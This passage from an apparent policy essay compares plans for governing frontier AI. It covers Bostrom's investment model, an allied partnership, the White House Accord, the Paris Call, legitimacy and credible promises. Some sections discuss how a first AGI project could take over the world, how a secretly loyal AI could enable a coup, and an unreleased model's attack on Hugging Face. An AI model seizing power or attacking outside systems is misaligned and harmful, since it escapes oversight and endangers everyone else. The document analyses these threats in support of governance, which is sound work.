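The host government would keep its ordinary power to regulate. In the American version, the US government could forbid a product, vet staff to keep out spies, or stop development until the company met safety standards. The government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Ideally, it would put these promises into laws and treaties.

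The company could also make itself harder to seize. It might keep some data centres and model weights abroad, where other governments could take them if the US government broke its promises. Or foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to the data centres in the United States. For example, the chips might run only while at least four of nine governments keep sending a regular signal, so six governments would have to withhold their signals to stop them.

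Bostrom thinks property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty, and some history supports him. Britain worked on the atomic bomb with the United States under wartime agreements that promised full cooperation after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. American courts apply a later act of Congress over even a ratified treaty when the two conflict. The Fifth Amendment, however, protects private property by requiring due process and fair compensation when the government takes it, and foreign shareholders can also sue under the amendment.

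One of his examples shows the limits of this protection. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them within a decade, after the discovery of gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal taking and awarded about $100 million. The Sioux have never accepted the money, because they want the land. A country that had lost its say over AGI might also reject compensation that came a century late.

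The Fifth Amendment also doesn't protect foreign shareholders from many of the risks they face. American courts seldom award compensation when a regulation merely makes a company less valuable, and an ordinary tax is not a taking. The US government could therefore ban AGI Corp from selling its best models abroad, which Bostrom thinks it might want to do, and it would probably owe the foreign shareholders nothing. Its promise about taxes would be no stronger than a treaty, since a later Congress could repeal it.

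### Who gets the money and the votes

Suppose AGI Corp makes a profit of $1 trillion in a year, pays 21% of it ($210 billion) in American corporate tax, and distributes the remaining $790 billion among 1,000 equal shares. The holdings below are invented, but the votes per share come from Bostrom's illustration.

| Holder | Shares | Payout | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10 class C | $7.9 billion | 55% |
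| American investors | 490 class B | $387 billion | 27% |
| Investors in countries that accept the safety framework | 300 class B | $237 billion | 17% |
| A Chinese state fund | 200 class A | $158 billion | 1% |
| Everyone else | None | Nothing | None |

The founders control the company although they own only 1% of it. China gets a fifth of the payout but has almost no influence, so its stake would do little to reassure a government worried about how the company might use AGI. Bostrom wants profits and votes to be widely spread, and a smaller gap in voting power between the share classes would help spread the votes.

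A farmer in Malawi who owns no shares, and whose government and pension fund own none either, gets nothing. An American without shares would benefit by about $620 if the US government spent the $210 billion equally on the country's roughly 340 million residents. The Chinese fund's payout comes to about $113 for each Chinese citizen, before subtracting what the fund paid for the shares.

How much investors gain depends heavily on the price they pay. One commenter on the paper declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion, and noted that the company was by then planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Later investors pay a price that already reflects expected profits. Opening the market to them lets them share in further growth, but the earliest investors keep the biggest gains.

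Bostrom answers that poor people would probably get even less from the realistic alternatives. He compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. It would be 0.96 for a project owned by the US government, even if every American had an equal stake, because about 96% of the world's people would have none. Charities, religious organisations and state funds could also buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them.

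The comparison is fair for profits but much weaker for influence. In the example above, a few founders hold 55% of the votes. If the other 45% were as unequal as ordinary share ownership, the Gini coefficient for votes would also be about 0.96. An American government project could also share its profits abroad, just as a charity could buy shares.

Bostrom also considers an argument that none of this matters. If AGI eventually makes whole galaxies available, even a slightly generous sole owner could give every living person several solar systems. He doesn't rely on this argument, partly because people care about how much they have compared with others, and partly because the prospect may not comfort anyone while the race continues.

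### The dual veto

Under open global investment, a dangerous project needs the agreement of both the company and the host government, whereas in a government laboratory only the government has to agree. The company can refuse to build or release a system, and the government can forbid it. Bostrom calls this a dual veto, and he thinks it would also make it harder for either one to use AGI to seize power.

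The government's veto adds more safety the more independent it is of the company's. Suppose each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 30% of the time. Both would approve it 9% of the time if their errors were independent, but 30% of the time if officials simply trusted the company's tests.

The company's veto is also less useful when there are several companies. If five companies could each build such a model and judged independently, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead is 83%. Preventing that mistake would then depend almost entirely on the government. A veto also works only on decisions that someone submits for approval. It could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, because nobody at OpenAI decided to carry it out.

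Foreigners have no veto in this scheme because both decision-makers are in the same country. Foreigners can still regulate AI products in their own countries and vote their shares. They could also sue in American courts if AGI Corp had a legal duty to benefit the public and neglected it.

Several commenters thought the paper was too kind to the people now running AI companies. The commenter who had turned down Anthropic objected to rewarding founders and early investors who, in their view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. Governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. But the host would also have promised not to impose punitive taxes, so someone would have to decide which taxes count as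 punitive.

Another commenter argued that the profit motive corrupts companies, as it did in the tobacco industry, and that the builders of a superintelligence could make it favour themselves over their shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too. He thought the comparison might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to run a company or a government project. On that view, the case for the model depends less on institutions than it first appears.

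Another objection concerned China, where courts protect investors less reliably and the state interferes more in companies. Bostrom said that foreign investors in a Chinese version could by definition rely on their rights, so the problem made such a version less likely rather than less desirable. This implies that, in practice, the model suits the United States much better than China, its main rival.

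One commenter wanted nobody to build AGI at all. Bostrom replied that the paper doesn't address whether anyone should, but he also defended building it. He argued that a safe AGI could lengthen lives so much that people alive today could expect to live longer with AGI than without it, even if the chance of making it safe were quite small. The commenter would not accept even a 1% risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf.

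### Compared with government and joint projects

Bostrom compares his model with three others: a secret American effort like the Manhattan Project, a shared laboratory like CERN, and a commercial consortium of states like Intelsat. His model's main advantage over all three is that the companies already exist, have money and want to continue. A government would not have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars or persuade researchers to change employers.

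He also objects to a new Manhattan Project because secrecy weakens democratic control. Harry Truman, as vice president, didn't know about the original until Roosevelt died. A CERN for AGI would be fairer to other countries, but its international staff would make theft more likely, and it would probably move more slowly than a company. Intelsat is closest to his model because its members invested money and earned a return. He would also let private investors in, since wealthy people who own part of a company have a personal reason to oppose its seizure.

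He concedes that Intelsat has two advantages. An official partnership of governments may seem more appropriate than a foreign corporation to develop AGI. Other countries might also negotiate a better deal on tax than in the example above, where the US government collected $210 billion before foreign shareholders received anything.

None of the four would stop outsiders from building AGI without a further agreement. Bostrom admits that China might close its own programme for a joint project between governments but not for an American company. He considers both unlikely at present, and suggests starting with a company and adding treaties when they become possible. This is sensible, but governments would find it harder to take rights away from millions of shareholders later than to withhold them now.

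American policy would also have to change before a rival could buy a large stake. He notes that a US government committee can already block foreign investments on security grounds or limit the investors' votes and access to information. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 brought the industry a little closer to his model but left this policy in place.

### An alliance that builds with companies

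Belfield, who proposed the IAEA for AI, has also outlined a public-private partnership led by the United States. Its members would include Britain, some EU countries, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would jointly fund giant data centres and train frontier models there. The nearest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several allied countries. Allies that contribute more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

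The partnership would start with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model with them, and let people in member countries use it remotely or through licensed companies. If that worked, they would repeat it on a larger scale every one to two years. Eventually, manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it. Private companies would still be allowed to train frontier models, but they would struggle to do so on older hardware.

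The plan differs from open global investment in who pays and who decides. Allied governments would put in public money and get access to the models, whereas Bostrom's investors buy shares and get dividends and votes. The allies would probably have no formal votes. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could object or leave. China could not join, and he thinks a joint project with it is neither feasible nor desirable. He would try to reassure China by sharing edited risk assessments and some information about training runs.

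The proposed international agency could inspect the partnership, an outside check that AGI Corp lacks. If Washington ignored its partners, they could withdraw their money and stop supplying equipment. That could put more pressure on Washington than a shareholder's vote, since the most advanced chips depend on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers. But Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could withhold support for long, because they rely on the United States for defence against China.

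He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are one author's judgements, and counting the first places would be a mistake, because the allied project's advantages depend on someone launching it. Bostrom gives more weight to what could happen soon, which largely explains why the two reach different conclusions.

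### The White House Accord

Both of those plans exist only on paper. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed something much more modest, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four measures for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

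1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The measures are voluntary for now, though the text says it may later make sense to turn them into law.

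More detail came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to Reuters, the White House announced that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

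Dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but an auditor can only be as strict as the controls he is checking. If a company programs an alarm to sound only after its agents have been attacking an outside server for an hour, the auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works. Common standards might prevent this if they turn out to be demanding. But the accord makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and its published terms don't limit how capable a model may become or how fast.

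Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told WBOI that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger. Amodei, who signed the accord, said how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

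### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about fifty participants, in person and by video, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers promise to publish what is known about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

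Governments, developers and researchers also promise a common method for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will improve early warnings of serious incidents and study whether to create an international mechanism for cooperation.

Six states signed the AI safety declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups joined them. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’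 what can it do?* counts Japan as an early supporter, but NTV does not list Japan.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit. SpaceX is also missing from the list. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, but in September Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Britain took part without signing. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham plans to make AI a leading topic when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

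| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | Six American companies, but not legally | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, but not legally |
| **Who checks?** | An internal team, an auditor hired by the company and a board committee | Independent experts, with some results made public |
| **What happens on breach?** | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

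The Call allows better checking than the accord, because outsiders could compare published results from different companies. The accord covers more of the most advanced developers and sets deadlines, while the French presidency's statement on the Call gave no timetable, according to Libnanews. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

Both agreements have some force, since a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could be liable under ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors. But a company that openly abandoned its promises would probably face only criticism. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the Call's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

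Canada, Finland and Norway, which all signed the Call, had already joined September's appeal to explore an international oversight body, Karadeglija reports. In the Call, which companies also had to accept, they agreed only to study a mechanism for cooperation.

The governments' promise on liability may matter more than anything the companies signed. If France or Canada made developers pay for damage done by their AI agents, courts could enforce that against Google or Meta as well, at least where they do business. But the promise could also lead to limits on what developers owe, because governments say they want to give companies legal certainty, and a low cap on damages would provide it.

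## Legitimacy and the concentration of power

Some people would object to a pact between AI companies even if it were lawful, well designed and as effective as any treaty, because they think a few companies have no right to decide for everyone. Others worry more about what the first owner of a superintelligence, whether a company or a government, could do to the rest of the world. Both are objections of principle, so they would stand even if the plans worked.

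### Who should have a say

Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, said in February 2026 that the future of AI can't be decided by a handful of countries or left to "the whims of a few ...". The full argument has four premises: AI exposes nearly everyone to a grave risk; people should have a say in a decision that exposes them to such a risk; governments, unlike companies, speak for those people; and an international body speaks for them better than any single government, because the risk crosses borders. The conclusion is that governments should make the decision together.

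Decent evidence supports the first premise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. They considered nearly every sector vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to frontier developers, governments and standards bodies. For each risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, above 5% even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. People who study these risks may worry about them more than most, but the argument holds even if the chance of a very large harm is small.

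### Does exposure give a claim to a vote?

The second premise applies the all-affected principle from political theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but only Americans can vote for a government that might stop him. People outside the United States are in much the same position with American AI companies.

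The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he also saw that it had strange results. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections. Similarly, a new bakery may ruin the old one across the street, yet hardly anyone thinks the old baker should get a vote on whether it opens. AI is different because the possible harm includes death, and nobody could escape it by moving away.

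But a right to protection is different from a right to vote. Stilz, a critic of the all-affected principle, defines it in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* as a right to take part in the procedure that governs a decision, by voting or influencing it directly in some other way. Fung and Gray note that some apparent violations of the principle may actually be denials of fundamental rights. Suppose 60% of the world's adults voted to build an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the expected death toll would be 82 million. The vote would settle the matter if people had only a right to a say, but if they have a right not to face such a risk without agreeing to it, the majority can't waive that right for the other 40%.

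The principle also applies to slowing AI development. A cancer patient whom a more capable AI might cure has a lot to lose from a pause, so anyone who uses the principle against AI companies has to listen to her too.

People exposed to a grave and unavoidable risk seem to have a claim to some influence over decisions about it, though not necessarily an equal vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak before the decision or a legal duty on the decision-maker to examine the decision's effects on others. Even these would rule out a few executives deciding alone.

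### Whom governments speak for

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that anyone who decides on behalf of others needs their authorisation. Voters can give it directly in an election, or an elected body can delegate it. AI companies have neither form of authorisation, so they represent only themselves, even if they try to pass on citizens' concerns.

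Private bodies can acquire authority when governments delegate it to them. Under the Geneva Conventions, for example, the Red Cross monitors how states apply the laws of war. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, has some delegated authority because it works under an act of Congress and the supervision of a public agency. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no delegated authority unless a legislature granted it. Erman and Furendal point out that governments usually delegate such tasks to civil society groups with a moral mission, and think companies are unlikely to qualify.

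This test also disqualifies many governments. Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out, so by this standard it has no more authority to speak for them than OpenAI has to speak for its customers. The monarchies of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined elected leaders in signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. An autocracy's signature is still useful, because the government can control its own developers and presumably wants its people to survive, but the signature doesn't show that those people had a say.

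Elected governments are accountable to voters only in their own countries. Americans can vote out a president who handles AI badly, though they can't vote out Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The roughly 96% of the world's population who live outside the United States can't vote out either of them.

Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, though he admits it is not adequately equipped for this shift in power (UN News Service, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework, Warns of Historic Shift in Power*, 2026). The UN represents countries much better than it represents people, because each country has one vote in the General Assembly whatever its population. A citizen of Barbados therefore counts for more than 1,100 times as much as an American. Weighting votes by population would correct this, but it would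 give India and China together more than a third of the votes, and China's share would go to a government its people can't remove. Erman and Furendal add that citizens find it hard to follow or influence institutions so far from their daily lives. An international body would therefore represent more of the people at risk than any single government does, but it would answer to them less directly than an elected government answers to its voters.

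### Consent, fair procedure and good results

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "legitimate". A decision may be legitimate because the people it affects agreed to it, because a fair procedure produced it, or because it turned out well.

Governance cannot depend on everyone's consent, because a single refusal among 8.2 billion people would stop everything. Defenders of governance by companies usually point to results, arguing that companies know their systems best and can act fast. OpenAI's pause in September was sensible even though it had no public mandate. Erman and Furendal object that judging governance by its results assumes somebody has already chosen the goals. One person may care most about preventing extinction, another about keeping her job or curing a disease, and a company that promises good results has already decided which of these to put first. But a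 fair procedure would not be enough if it led to everyone's death.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for grading the legitimacy of procedures. The top grade requires democratic authorisation through a deliberative legislature. The bottom grade, "failing", is for private actors who exercise something like government power without answering to the people affected. A capability limit that companies negotiated and enforced themselves would probably fail. An industry body under a public agency would probably earn the second-lowest grade, "strained", which covers delegation to non-democratic actors. A UN agency partly run by autocracies would probably earn the same grade, because its democratic basis would be open to dispute. On this scale, a well-supervised industry body is about as legitimate as such a UN agency, and a national law passed after open debate is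 more legitimate than either, though it covers only one country.

The legitimacy argument is therefore a strong case against companies deciding alone, but a much weaker one for any particular international body. Altman (2026) accepts much of it in *Our principles*, writing that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, which should not be "just made by AI labs".

### The first AGI project as a world government

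Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a laboratory could come to rule the world without intending to. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose orders it will follow, and the most obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project will soon have superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from catching up. The project itself would decide whether to give any of this power away.

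Forethought doesn't claim that this will happen. Whether it does depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts, whether the project can manage without outside suppliers, and who can interfere.

| First to build AGI | Who could stop it from outside | Who could stop it from inside |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own government, which can watch it and seize it | The board, shareholders and staff |
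| One state | Other countries, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking parts | Courts, legislators and voters, if it has them |
| A coalition of states | Very few, since it may control most of the armed force and chip supply | Any member that can block the use of the system |

A company is the least likely of these to dominate the world, because its government starts with far more force. But a company also has the weakest internal checks. A chief executive with a superintelligence might outwit or ignore the board, and corporate law was never meant to control political power. Forethought expects that the government would step in and hastily set up a state project without allies. It therefore thinks this danger strengthens the case for a coalition of democratic governments. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. The coalition would also govern under temporary rules,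 because its members could design better ones later.

Forethought prefers this coalition to a global democracy, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

Another of Forethought's reasons is less convincing. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only one more. By this method, letting nine more people share a dictator's power counts as much as including the last 7.2 billion people. This may be a fair way to measure the diversity of moral views, which is Forethought's concern, because adding a person to a group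 that is already very large seldom adds a new view. But it is a poor measure of what the coalition owes to the people it leaves out.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives as its best guess that combining Western countries' AGI development into a single project would probably do more harm than good. That conclusion is very uncertain, and the other note discusses only what would be desirable if the first project might become a world government, so the two don't contradict each other. They are still in tension, because a coalition's joint laboratory could also be a single project.

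A single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps only slightly more than good regulation could. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining all Western chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to stop, but China could respond by combining its own. A government that had centralised development to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

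Security could improve because there would be fewer laboratories to protect and more government help, but it could also get worse because the remaining laboratory would be a far more attractive target.

It is clearer that the project would concentrate power. With no Western rival, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. A coup would be easier because fewer independent experts could notice if somebody trained the AI to secretly obey one person. The project would also work more closely with the US government, under the supervision of a single president. Rules could limit these dangers, but Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop such a powerful project from ignoring the rules. Forethought's conclusion depends on its view that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals of its own) is below 10%. Someone who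 put that chance at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for less racing.

### Does competition protect anyone?

Competition among several companies could keep any one of them from dominating, because each has a reason to expose the others' misconduct and to offer customers better models at lower prices. Altman also argues for spreading power, by putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, because otherwise a few companies would control superintelligence.

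Access to AI gives people less power than Altman suggests. ChatGPT customers can use only what OpenAI chooses to sell, and only until it stops selling it. OpenAI also has its newest models before anyone else does, and one of its unreleased models carried out most of the July attack. Altman accepts that people may sometimes have to give up some of this access for safety, and that developers may sometimes have to work with governments before going further.

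Critics answer that a cartel of leading companies would not disperse power. That depends on what the companies agree to. If they limit how capable their models may become, but still compete on price and report one another's accidents, no company could get far ahead, and the limit might spread power better than unrestricted competition would. If they also agreed on prices, on who may join or on which accidents to conceal, customers and governments would face a single bloc. A public supervisor could help keep the agreement narrow. Without one, the public would have to rely on rivalry among companies that had already agreed to limit that rivalry.

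### A year ahead of everyone else

If a company in California reaches superintelligence a year before anyone else, the size of its lead depends on how fast AI progresses. If the amount of useful work AI systems can do doubles every four months, the company's systems can do eight times as much as its nearest rival's. If it doubles every month, they can do about 4,000 times as much, and competition no longer protects anyone.

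At first, the chief executive would probably control the system. The US government could seize the data centres, but only if it knew what was in them. If it acted within weeks, the company's lead would pass to one president with no foreign partners and no settled plan. If it found out after ten months, it might be too late to seize anything. Independent evaluators inside the company could help the government find out sooner, provided they were free to warn it.

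If the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan built advanced AI together, hardly anyone outside could stop them, so misuse would be more frightening in this case. But a president who wanted to turn the system against his opponents, at home or abroad, would have to overcome the other governments. They could stop him only if they had real control over the machines, such as the shared keys and kill switches MacAskill describes. If all the engineers and working copies were in the United States, and Washington could run the system alone, the result would be much the same as when it seizes the company.

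The coalition has the better claim to legitimacy because voters authorised its governments, whereas nobody authorised the company. But this advantage is limited, since the nine countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population, and the rest would have authorised neither project. Elections might not help much within the year either, because many voters would not get one in time, so courts and partner governments would matter more.

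An international coalition is safer than a corporate collaboration if at least two governments can independently stop the AI system. If only one can, the coalition loses most of this advantage.

Preventing anyone from getting a year ahead might be better still. Forethought suggests outside oversight of the leading developer and requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader could also have to sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). Buyers would be about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold each year and only a month behind if it grew tenfold each month, although the gap in capability might be just as large.

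These measures conflict with MacAskill's wish for a large lead. Such a lead would let careful developers stop safely, but it would also let a ruthless one dominate everyone else. People who mainly fear losing control of AI have reason to want one careful project far ahead, while those who mainly fear tyranny have reason to prefer several close together.

### Countries without a frontier developer

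Most governments have no prospect of being a year ahead in AI, and many have begun to complain about it. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Mottley says that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

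The most concrete response so far is the call, published by Finland's president, for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign, and 32 states had joined by November, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. But most of the governments asking for a say lack the power to grant it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch.

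In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects to the heads of state's call for strict control of advanced AI. He argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He says the EU and the United States could enforce their existing laws now and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. That would also protect people in Kenya, but would not give them a say.

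Access to AI is a separate issue. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). WAM reports that the UN already supports a network of 27 training and research centres. These could help with problems that commercial developers neglect, such as models that work badly and less safely in African languages or Caribbean creoles. Ho and colleagues want their Frontier AI Collaborative to work with local businesses on such needs, because companies may charge more for their products than poor countries can afford.

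Other proposals offer countries benefits for joining an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes shared technology as an incentive for states behind the frontier, and cites a suggestion that leading states might also favor sharing because it would enlarge their markets. Hausenloy and colleagues would write benefit sharing into MAGIC's founding treaty, partly because a worldwide ban on development outside MAGIC works only if nearly every country takes part.

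If the benefits are a reward for joining, members can withdraw them from a country that breaks the rules. But rich countries can't fairly threaten to withhold benefits that they owe everyone else for exposing them to danger. A country that came to depend on borrowed AI would also find it harder to object to the lender's later actions.

The sums could be small, too. MacAskill reserves 10% of the profit for countries that stay out of his project but respect its limits. On a profit of $1 trillion, that would be $100 billion, or about $13 for each person outside the nine founding countries. Barbados would get less than $4 million. The payments would grow if superintelligence made the project much richer, but by then Barbados would have no way to insist on them.

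Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. This is partly because a government that expects a foreign laboratory to rule it may steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Forethought would still be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project, so China would have to rely largely on the assurances.

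## What makes a promise credible, and how past promises have fared

Other parties besides China would also have to rely on assurances. OpenAI would have to trust Anthropic to respect a capability limit, and the smaller founders of MacAskill's project would have to trust Washington to leave the kill switches connected. How reasonable such trust is depends on whether the promiser means the promise, can deliver on it, and will still have reason to keep it when doing so requires a sacrifice.

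Even a sincere promise can fail. A founder may promise that no foreign spy will ever steal his model, but he can't ensure it. A company may promise to stop training at a certain point, know how to do it, and still change its mind two years later because a rival is about to overtake it.

A good penalty for breaking a promise makes the company's sincerity less important. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a company means its promise to pause. If it does, there is a 90% chance that it will be able to pause, and then a 50% chance that it will still have reason to. The chance that it will pause is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. Proof of its sincerity would raise this only to 45%. A penalty for not pausing that raised the 50% to 90% would raise the chance of a pause to 65%, or to 81% if the penalty worked equally well on a company that never meant its promise.

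### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. A costly signal is a step that sincere people are much more willing to take than insincere ones, usually because someone who is bluffing would lose more by taking it.

Suppose there are 200 AI companies, of which 100 sincerely intend to slow down and 100 do not. An observer who can't tell them apart starts with a 50% belief that any one of them is sincere. Now 95 of the sincere companies and 90 of the others publish a statement in favour of slowing down. Since 95 of these 185 companies are sincere, the observer's belief in a company that made the statement rises only to 51%. Later, 60 of the sincere companies and 15 of the others take a costly step, such as letting outsiders inspect their work and publish what they find. Since 60 of these 75 companies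 are sincere, seeing a company take that step would raise a 50% belief to 80%.

An action is evidence of sincerity to the extent that sincere companies are more likely than others to take it. Sincere companies are four times as likely as the others to take the costly step, but only about 1.06 times as likely to make the free statement. A sceptic who initially saw a 20% chance that a company was sincere would raise that to 50% after the costly step, but only to 21% after the statement.

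A company's silence can be better evidence of its intentions than a statement. Only five sincere companies and ten insincere ones failed to make the statement that required nothing of them, so the probability that a silent company is sincere falls from 50% to 33%. By this reasoning, Meta's refusal in September to endorse a slower pace was better evidence of its intentions than the other companies' endorsements were of theirs.

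Cheap talk can be useful when nobody gains by lying, as when two drivers agree which side of the road to use. It is less reliable in the milder version of the two-company game, even though each company would pace if it were sure that the other would. A company that means to race would still like its rival to pace, because it then gets 2.5 instead of 2, so it would make the same promise as a company that means to pace. The economist Robert Aumann noticed this problem in 1990.

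Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to classify. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is about $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. One morning's rise proves little, since share prices move for many reasons, but if investors reward delays, an insincere company would delay too.

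Anthropic has also started to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on the next one. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The difference is roughly what one would expect of a company that will accept a short delay alone but wants its competitors to share a long one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Outsiders often can't tell which of these is happening.

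### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had drawn up. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following year. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can do, study risks to society and work on problems such as disease and climate change.

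In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

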